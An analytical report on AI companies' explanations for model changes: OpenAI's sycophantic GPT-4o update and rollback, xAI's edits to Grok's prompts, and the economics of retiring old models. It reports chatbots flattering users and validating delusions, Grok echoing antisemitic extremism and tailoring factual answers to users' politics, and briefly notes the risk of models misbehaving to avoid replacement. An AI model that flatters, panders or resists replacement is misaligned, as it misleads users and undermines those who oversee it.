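*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, describes how OpenAI chose the update. It is based on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff came to call HH, stood out in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

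HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI released HH.

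This confirms most of what OpenAI said in May. The user tests were favourable, and the company relied on them even though some of the staff best placed to judge the model's personality were uneasy. The reporters also found that OpenAI's teams investigated the failure and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

OpenAI told the public that users "liked" the update, but the Times reported that the favourable test results also included users coming back more often. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had also become an important measure of success at the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage, and that this was controversial at the time. OpenAI did list "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure,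 but few readers would have gathered from that phrase that people returned more often to the winning version.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people also return to things that are bad for them, which raises the return rate too. OpenAI had some evidence of this before it released HH. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people might talk to ChatGPT more. Still, the findings appeared in March 2025, a month before the update, and gave OpenAI a reason to investigate a higher return rate before treating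 it as good news.

OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later.

The Times and OpenAI disagree about whether staff flagged sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote in May that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Times reports that Model Behavior had a Slack channel about sycophancy before the release, but gives no date for it. If that is right, somebody had flagged the problem. OpenAI could reply that an informal discussion is not part of a formal test, or that the channel was about GPT-4o in general, since it acknowledged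 having discussed that risk "for a while". The messages would settle this. If staff used the channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before 24 April, OpenAI's sentence was at best very narrowly worded.

OpenAI's account of how it publicized the update contains a smaller inconsistency. In May it wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But on the day of the release, Sam Altman had posted that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI did concede that it had given too little information about the changes in its release notes.

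### Why OpenAI gave approval so much weight

OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be accurate and still be incomplete. The company explained how the training could have gone wrong, but said little about why it had added the ratings as a signal or why it trusted users' reactions over its own testers. It wrote that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that "we build these models for our users".

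The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, since its valuation depended partly on making the chatbot lucrative. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that people credited GPT-4o with helping to produce large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end.

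The October memo shows that daily use was a target six months after the update, which makes it more plausible that daily use mattered in April but doesn't prove it. The reports about return rates also concern how OpenAI chose between finished versions, and nobody has reported why engineers added the thumbs signal. Another Decoder article, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". The Times reporters say that the metrics prevailed, but not what executives thought the metrics meant. An executive who believed, as Wong does, that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful would have seen no conflict between growth and quality.

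Court filings have so far added allegations, but very little evidence, that OpenAI meant the model to be sycophantic. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence". One exchange it quotes took place on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update, so the update cannot have caused it. Florida sued in June 2026, and in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's complaint discusses sycophancy by citing OpenAI's own statement of April 2025, which cannot show intent beyond what the company has already admitted.

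The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established this. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded by describing protections for younger users and promising further improvements, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

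On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Depending on how the states define those subjects, the records could include the Slack channel and the A/B test results for HH, so the subpoena may prove more useful than any of these complaints.

### Why OpenAI reversed the update

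OpenAI said it had withdrawn the update because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". The model was just as flattering on Friday, when OpenAI finished releasing it, as on Sunday, when the company decided to withdraw it, but by then the public had seen it. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and began complaining at once, and Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

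The complaints therefore also contributed to the withdrawal. OpenAI had launched HH after seeing both favourable test results and testers' doubts, so it would probably have kept HH for longer without the outcry. It did not hide the role of the complaints, thanking "everyone who's spoken up" in its first account and saying in its second that it had monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend.

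OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In both accounts, the company told users that they now had a more balanced version. This was true compared with HH, but the company did not mention that GG had the same fault.

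The explanation about thumbs ratings also does not account for GG, because a reward signal that OpenAI introduced in April cannot have made a March model sycophantic. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the ones they preferred. That is also training on approval, and it could have the same effect more gradually.

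### Verdicts

OpenAI only partly explained the release in April. It attributed the episode to a mistake in how it used feedback, but didn't mention its decision to launch despite testers' doubts. If OpenAI had acted on those doubts, the public would never have used HH, regardless of how badly the training had gone.

OpenAI said in May that it had released the update because users who tried it responded well. The evidence supports this explanation, and several employees told the Times much the same. The rate at which users returned was part of that response, not a separate, larger reason that OpenAI left out. The verdict would change to "partly supported" if records showed that executives would have released the update for its return rate even if users had disliked its answers.

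The stated reason for the withdrawal is also supported. Nobody disputes that HH was sycophantic, and users complained because it was. But the reason applies only to how sycophantic this one update was. OpenAI replaced HH with another sycophantic model, so the withdrawal did not mean that it would stop offering them.

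## xAI's explanations for changing Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers people who tag it in posts on X, the social network xAI owns. Musk publicly complains about individual answers and sometimes promises to have them changed. Outsiders can therefore compare xAI's stated reasons for a change with what visibly triggered it, which they could seldom do with OpenAI. xAI's broadest stated reason is that Grok should be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

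### What outsiders can read

xAI can change Grok's answers by editing its written instructions, known as the system prompt, or by retraining the model. An edit is easy to undo, whereas retraining can alter answers that nobody meant to touch.

Anyone can read an instruction and see roughly what its writer wanted, but a model's weights can't be read this way, because no single number among them stands for an opinion about abortion or the press. Outsiders can find out what retraining did only by questioning the model before and after, which shows how its answers changed but not what the company was trying to achieve. Prompts are limited evidence too, because an instruction can have effects its author never intended. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,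 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

xAI has published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, since May 2025. Among the major AI companies that The Verge checked for *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, only xAI and Anthropic did this. Much of the evidence against xAI exists because of that decision, and a company that kept its prompts secret would have been harder to criticise.

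### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as business software, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

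The claim that a prompt edit caused the replies is well supported. A new instruction would explain why Grok suddenly kept raising one subject in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists independently pointed to the prompt.

xAI's claim that the edit was unauthorised cannot be tested, because the company named nobody and did not explain how the change got past review. Kröger and Barkett (2025), who wanted to use the altered prompt in an experiment, note in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never released it. Grok blamed "some rogue employee" in its replies, but a chatbot has no inside knowledge of its maker's staff and may have been repeating the company's statement.

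Some people suspected Musk, who had promoted similar claims about South Africa. But an employee hoping to please him could also have made the edit, so his views don't show who was responsible. In February, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too. The earlier incident makes the May explanation more believable, because it suggests that a single employee could edit the prompt. But it also means that xAI had known about the weakness for three months.

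### Sixteen hours in July

Musk announced on Friday 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time that Sunday, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, the company added lines to the published prompt instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

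Grok's posts became much worse on Tuesday 8 July, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". American lawmakers wrote to Musk on 21 July that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than a hundred times within an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July and paused Grok's replies that evening.

xAI blamed a code update rather than Sunday's edit, the obvious suspect. In a statement late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company said that the update, at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday, had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for sixteen hours, until about 3 pm on Tuesday. xAI said it had run experiments to find which instructions caused the behavior, including ablations, in which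 engineers remove one part at a time and see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo whatever extremism it found in a thread.

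The timing fits this account. Sunday's edit had been in place for more than thirty hours before the Monday update, and the worst posts came after the update. It also fits that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which would have been reckless if its engineers thought that instruction had produced the Hitler posts.

Outsiders still can't test xAI's explanation of the posts, though nothing contradicts it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updates by hand. If xAI's explanation is right, anyone who consulted the public prompts on 8 July would have blamed the wrong instruction, two months after the company had promised that the public could review every change. xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments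 either.

The explanation also leaves out why the old instructions existed. An accident may have brought them back, but somebody at xAI had written them. They also told Grok to be "maximally based", according to TheBlaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*. "Based" is internet slang for being admirably unafraid to hold opinions that offend people. xAI had deliberately asked for something similar again on Sunday. As far as anyone can tell, the company described the technical failure accurately enough, but it didn't mention that it had been trying to make Grok less polite about politics.

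Musk gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This shifts some of the blame to users, but some of the antisemitic replies came without such prompting, and xAI itself had instructed Grok to match the tone of a thread.

### Answers that Musk wanted changed

In June 2025 an X user criticised Grok for saying that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk agreed with the user, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another case, in which Grok was asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk regularly worries about.

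The New York Times tested whether such changes formed a pattern. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. This method isolates the effect of the instructions well, because the questions stayed the same while the prompt changed. However, the results are reconstructions, not records of the answers users received.

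With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. That doesn't strictly contradict the answer Musk disliked, which was about how deadly the violence was, not how often it happened. The Decoder notes that several studies support that earlier answer, so on that evidence Musk was not correcting an error.

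Across all the questions, the results were more mixed than The Decoder's title implies. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But they had moved answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder says only that answers on social topics "still leaned left", which obscures the leftward shift. If xAI was steering Grok to the right, the most likely explanation for that shift is that instructions like "distrust the media" are an imprecise way to get particular answers.

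In the two cases where Musk promised a fix, his objection was almost certainly one reason for the change. He complained, said a change was coming, and the answer then changed in the direction he wanted. Because he did this openly, his posts are better evidence of why xAI changed Grok than the company's formal statements. The posts don't show whether he wanted neutral answers or answers that matched his opinions. He may not distinguish the two, and if he sincerely believes his own views are neutral, he isn't using neutrality as a pretext.

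One change went against Musk's apparent interest. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The model displays some of its working, and users saw that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering. AFP confirmed that, when asked whether humans should colonise Mars, it first looked up his latest posts on the subject. The published prompt did not tell it to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's. The company then instructed it to base answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This suggests that xAI did not only want a mouthpiece for its owner, although the behaviour had also become embarrassing by then.

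### Bias in the model itself

Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left has a fair amount of support. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. Timoneda's own experiment scored answers about abortion from 0, for illegal in all cases, to 10, for legal in all cases. OpenAI's model averaged 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user. Its answers to strong liberals averaged 8.40, while strong conservatives got a compromise averaging 4.82. However, in other research, most models that lean left on questionnaires voted like moderates when given real Swiss referendums. Still, xAI could reasonably think that an uncorrected model would have a political slant.

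The Times found that the version of Grok xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the public bot's instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant on X comes from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison shows that the instructions affected Grok's answers, but if ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, answers similar to theirs aren't necessarily neutral.

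Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, and on 12 July 2025 he gave a reason for changing more than its instructions. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model that a company trains on a vast amount of material before adapting it for a product. Musk said the next foundation model should be much better.

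The Times results suggest that Musk was right that prompts gave xAI poor control over Grok's politics. His description of the material as "garbage" is harder to check, because he could have meant false claims or true ones he disliked. Nobody can tell which he meant without a list of what xAI left out or rewrote, and why.

Timoneda compared Grok 3, the model involved in the May 2025 incident, with the newer Grok 4.3. The conversations with Grok 3 took place in February 2026 and those with Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a political identity over seven messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. There were fifty conversations for each identity, and another company's model scored the answers on the same scale from 0 to 10. The averages below exclude refusals.

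| User's identity | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.83 |

Grok 3's answers roughly matched the politics of both liberal and conservative users. Grok 4.3's answers still did this for strong conservatives but no longer did for liberals, and Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans more conservative. In xAI's favour, the table also shows that the gap between the answers for strong liberals and strong conservatives shrank from about nine points to about four, so Grok 4.3 tailored its answers to users less overall. Both models refused most of the time, so some of these averages are based on very few answers. If refusals are counted as 5, the midpoint, the change almost disappears, with overall averages of 5.10 and 4.72.

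Timoneda notes that the direction matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended it. It could be a side effect of training for another purpose.

### What would make neutrality testable

xAI uses "neutral" and "truth-seeking" too vaguely for its claims to be tested. Musk can call any answer he dislikes biased and its replacement a correction. The terms also mean different things, since a chatbot that is neutral between climate scientists and people who reject their findings is not seeking the truth.

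A truth-seeking model should give the same answer to a factual question regardless of who asks, and outsiders can check whether it does. Timoneda ran the same kind of conversation about climate change, scoring agreement with the scientific consensus from 0 to 10. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user, but only 6.78 with strong sceptics. In the two groups of sceptical users, 22 and 31 percent of its answers supported the sceptic's position outright. For four of the five other developers' systems, the averages for the most and least sceptical users differed by less than 0.2. Grok 4.3's results contradict its description as "maximally truth-seeking", but they don't show why xAI made any particular change, since nobody has traced these answers to one.

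xAI's claim that it changes Grok to make it neutral could be tested only if the company said before a change which answers it considers wrong and what evidence shows this. It would then have to publish Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions from before and after the change. The set should include questions on which Musk's own side is likely to be mistaken. If the change corrected only errors that annoyed Musk, xAI's reason would fail the test, because the company would have treated similar errors differently. For retraining, xAI would also have to publish its rules for removing or rewriting training material, because readers cannot work them out from the model's weights.

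Timoneda suggests that developers report results for a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one. For each, they would report how often the system answers, whether the user's politics affect either that rate or the position it takes, and what its refusals convey. An average score would miss most of this. Grok's average score hardly changed between the two releases.

Published prompts would be better evidence if outsiders could tell when they were incomplete, and Kröger and Barkett adapted a method that could help. An auditor asks a chatbot the same questions many times on two occasions and converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. Then a computer repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches and measures the similarity again:

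p = shuffles with similarity as low as the real one, or lower ÷ all shuffles

If p is below 0.05, chance is an unlikely explanation and the auditor concludes that something changed. Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between different prompts and none of the 13 between identical ones.

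That was a single, fairly blatant rewrite, and real edits may be subtler. The method can also react to even a typo in the prompt, and it doesn't identify what changed or why. But if Grok's answers shifted while its published prompt stayed the same, xAI would have to explain what else it had changed. A daily test like this might have caught the unpublished instructions of 7 July.

To check what retraining changed, researchers need the old model as well as the new one. Timoneda could compare the two releases only because of conversations saved in February. Users can no longer ask Grok 3 new questions.

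## Cost and capacity as reasons for retiring older models

Most retirements are routine. A developer tells customers that an old model will be retired, names a replacement and ends access a few months later. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls retiring models "currently necessary" because the cost and complexity of offering models to the public "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". In its documentation, Anthropic gives a different reason for retiring models, "to ensure capacity for new model releases".

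The cost reason is about money and effort, while the capacity reason is about a shortage of processors. A company can charge more for an old model that costs too much, but a higher price doesn't create more processors, and a new model can't use the ones running the old model. Once the company has plenty of processors, the capacity reason should no longer apply, though the cost reason still might. Both reasons can be true at once, since scarce processors are expensive.

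OpenAI's documentation is vaguer. OpenAI says that it regularly retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones, but launching a new model doesn't by itself explain why the old one has to be retired.

### What one more model costs

Before a model can answer requests, the developer has to load its weights into the memory of a group of processors. Each loaded copy, called a replica, occupies its processors whether or not anyone is using it, so even an unpopular model needs a minimum amount of hardware.

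Suppose one replica can handle 100 requests a second, and the developer keeps one spare replica of each model in case another fails. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes all models are the same size.

replicas for a model = (requests per second ÷ 100, rounded up) + 1

| Models | Requests per second | Replicas | Share of their capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One popular model | 10,000 | 101 | 99% |
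| Ten old models with 10 requests per second each | 100 | 20 | 5% |

The old models answer 1 percent of the requests but occupy 17 percent of the replicas. If the developer retired them and all their users moved to the popular model, it would need only one more replica of that model and would free nineteen overall.

Anthropic's claim holds exactly for these old models, because each adds two replicas. It is much less informative when every model is busy. Ten models with 1,000 requests a second each would need 110 replicas, about 9 percent more than the 101 needed for a single model with the same total traffic.

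Total cost therefore has two parts:

total cost = (cost per request × requests) + (minimum cost per model × models)

The second part grows linearly with the number of models, as Anthropic says. Whether this matters depends on how large it is compared with the first part, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of either.

Separate models also need more spare hardware for busy periods. If demand for ten models fluctuates independently and by similar amounts, ten separate reserves must total about three times the size of one shared reserve (10 ÷ √10, or 3.2), because the fluctuations partly cancel out in a shared reserve. The saving is smaller in practice because most people work at similar hours, so demand for the models tends to rise together.

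The claim that costs rise linearly with the number of models fails if old models can share hardware. A developer could keep four replicas for all ten old models and load a model's weights only when somebody asks for it. An eleventh model might then need no extra processors. Users would have to wait for the model to load, which would be intolerable in a customer service chatbot but fine for a researcher repeating an experiment. Engineers would also have to build and maintain the sharing system. With or without it, they have to check that each old model still works whenever they change the software that runs all the models or replace the processors.

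### Anthropic's own retirements

OpenAI's history shows that a developer can keep many models for a long time. It offered one version of GPT-4 from June 2023 until October 2026, longer than Anthropic has kept any model in general service. In July 2026, a developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread counted twenty chat models that would remain in OpenAI's API after all the shutdowns announced by then. This doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, because OpenAI may have had more customers and more processors to spread the cost over.

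Anthropic's retirement schedule shows nine models in service on 4 November 2025, when the company said that the cost of serving models grew linearly with their number, which forced it to retire some. On 3 December 2026 it listed eighteen, including two that it had already deprecated. Some of the eighteen may be variants that share hardware, but even so, Anthropic now supports many more models than it did then. It has evidently found more capacity and used it mainly for new models.

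The schedule also suggests that Anthropic retires models by age. It promises not to retire an active model until about a year after release, and it usually retires the model soon after that. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly twelve months, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 about thirteen, and Sonnet 4.5 fourteen. If so, a model's popularity makes little difference to when it is retired, though Anthropic could have chosen the age limit because of cost.

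Haiku 4.5 is an exception that fits the cost explanation fairly well. It came out about two weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and passed its earliest retirement date in October, but by 3 December Anthropic had not announced its retirement. Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap line and need less hardware. But Anthropic retired the mid-sized Sonnet 3 almost six months before the larger Opus 3 of the same generation, although cost alone would have favoured retiring Opus 3 first.

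Anthropic announced five rounds of retirements between February and November 2026, and three of the announcements came within two days of a new release. This timing suggests a link between retirements and releases. But each old model stayed in service for about two more months, so the processors running it weren't free when the new model launched. They could have helped Anthropic meet growing demand afterwards, or prepare for the following release. The timing also fits a wish to move customers to the latest model, since a company would wait until it had one to recommend.

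### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its chat product can still choose the model, and developers can request access to it through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users, including Anthropic staff, loved its character. The company also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, after the model said in a "retirement interview" that it would like to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic had promised such interviews in November 2025, along with a report on each retired model, and had tried one out on Claude Sonnet 3.6. That model was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published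 guidance for those users.

The exception is compatible with the claim that costs rise linearly, which Anthropic repeated in the same post. A company that can afford to keep one old model may not be able to afford ten, and Anthropic did not promise to do the same for others. But the exception weakens the claim that retirement is "necessary". Anthropic could afford to keep Opus 3 once it decided the model was worth the expense, so retiring any other single model presumably also involved a judgement that it was worth less. The company gives its reasons for valuing Opus 3 but has never explained why Sonnet 3.7, for example, fell short.

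Anthropic has been fairly open about the downsides of retiring models. It lists the loss to users and researchers, the risk that models will misbehave to avoid being replaced, and, more speculatively, harm to the models themselves. A company trying to make its decisions look good would probably have left these out, which is a modest reason to think Anthropic takes them seriously.

### Is the real cost upkeep?

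Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that Anthropic could keep its old models fairly cheaply. They work at Anima Labs, a group that opposes retirements largely on moral and safety grounds. They say that computing power is elastic, meaning a company can use more or less of it as demand changes, and that most of the expense of an old model comes from maintaining software and managing complexity.

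The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic cited "cost and complexity" from the start. If a replica cost $150,000 a year and an old model needed two, the hardware would cost $300,000 a year. Keeping the model working would cost the same if it took half the time of an engineer who costs $600,000 a year, so upkeep would be the larger cost only if it took more than half. Neither side has published the real figures.

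The argument about elasticity is weaker when processors are scarce, because a developer that can't get enough for its new model has to take them from something else it runs. Tessera and Janus reply that an old model uses less of the shared capacity as demand for it falls, so retiring it frees less. That is true only until the model reaches the minimum capacity it needs to run. In the example above, cutting each old model's traffic from 10 requests a second to one would free no processors.

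Tessera and Janus also suggest that other companies could host retired models. Amazon Bedrock sells dedicated capacity that customers pay for in advance, and they say running Claude this way requires minimal upkeep from Anthropic. They ask why Anthropic prohibits it for retired models. Since Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, it isn't clear how much of this is Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic does refuse such customers, the price of processors can't be the reason, because the customers would be paying it. Anthropic might still have to provide engineers, or might worry about the safety of a model it no longer updates.

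Their best evidence concerns a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic retired in October 2025. They say it was still in high demand, ahead of many newer models, citing figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They conclude that retiring it saved no money. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and a popular model may still be unprofitable. But a busy model doesn't leave much hardware idle, so the minimum cost of running an unpopular model doesn't easily explain this retirement. A general shortage of processors explains it better, especially if Anthropic could keep the same customers and use newer models to serve them more efficiently or earn more from them.

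### What happens to the customers

They mostly do, according to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026). Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to code) that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements, and used the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down to study timing.

Two people checked 300 of the matched commits by hand and found that only 62 percent were genuine migrations away from a retired model. After correcting for this, Kim estimated that 82 percent of genuine migrations happened after the shutdown date, though the share varied by provider.

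| Provider | Notice for generally available models | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 89% |
| OpenAI | At least six months | 66% |
| Google | An earliest possible shutdown date | 64% |

The checkers classed 40 percent of the late migrations as repairs to working products and 45 percent as planned changes that mentioned no fault. But some failures were easy to miss. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time instead of showing the error from its retired model.

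Longer notice went with fewer late migrations. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only 13 percent of migrations from it came after the shutdown. Moving off the API also meant rewriting code, though, which may have made people plan ahead. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, a notice period about 2.7 times as long went with roughly three-quarters lower odds of migrating late. If the relationship is causal, going from 60 days' notice to about 160 would reduce Anthropic's share of late migrations from 89 percent to something like 67 percent. Among the exceptions was an early GPT-4 model that could read images, which had six months' notice but still saw 97 percent of the commits replacing it come late.

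Of the 2,236 commits that named a destination, only 8 percent moved to another provider, while another 16 percent added a second provider and kept the first. Kim calls retirement a "forced upgrade funnel" and argues that developers could give longer notice without losing many customers. But longer notice means running the old model for longer, and whether that is cheap depends on the same costs that developers don't disclose.

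The 8 percent figure probably describes small projects better than large companies. Kim's method finds only commits in public code whose messages name the retired model, so it misses people who abandoned their projects or switched models without naming the old one.

Scientists lose more than programmers do when a model is retired, because a newer model can't reproduce the older one's results. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42 percent of them, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

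The 42 percent figure is now too low. GPT-4o, the second most used model, appeared in about 1,300 papers but had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues collected the dates in July 2026. OpenAI has since said that it will remove its remaining GPT-4o snapshots from the API in January 2027. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of those snapshots to extract the model names, so nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly either.

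Developers may still be right about their own costs, but those costs don't include the loss to researchers who can no longer repeat experiments on a retired model. Researchers could often tolerate a model that was slow to load, and Opus 3 shows that access on request is possible.

### Moving customers to newer models

Retiring a model moves customers to newer ones, and most of them stay with the same company. This benefits the developer, but it is a cause of the retirement only if the developer would otherwise have kept the old model longer.

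Judging by its prices, OpenAI doesn't seem to be following a simple policy of retiring cheap models to sell expensive ones. Some replacements do cost more. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 mini from its API on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that the recommended replacement costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and two and a half times as much for the text the model writes. The replacement for GPT-5 itself costs 60 percent more for text sent and the same for text written. However, Digital Matters, a site that advises people who run websites, reports in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that the model replacing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 costs less per unit of text than either. That model reasons before answering by default, so it may write more text and cost more anyway.

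AI companies are fairly open about wanting customers to move to newer models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's product strategy, that the company was encouraging developers to use GPT-5.1 for most new work. Those who did will have to move again by 1 April 2027, when GPT-5.1 leaves the API. Google planned to go further with two of its Gemini 2.5 models by automatically sending requests for them to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Applications would keep working, but their answers, speeds and costs would change.

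It is also hard to tell whether a developer is retiring a model to save money or to steer users to the latest one. In the serving example, the developer frees nineteen replicas only because the old models' users can move to the popular model and share its hardware. An executive who wants lower costs and one who wants everybody on the latest model would therefore support the same retirement.

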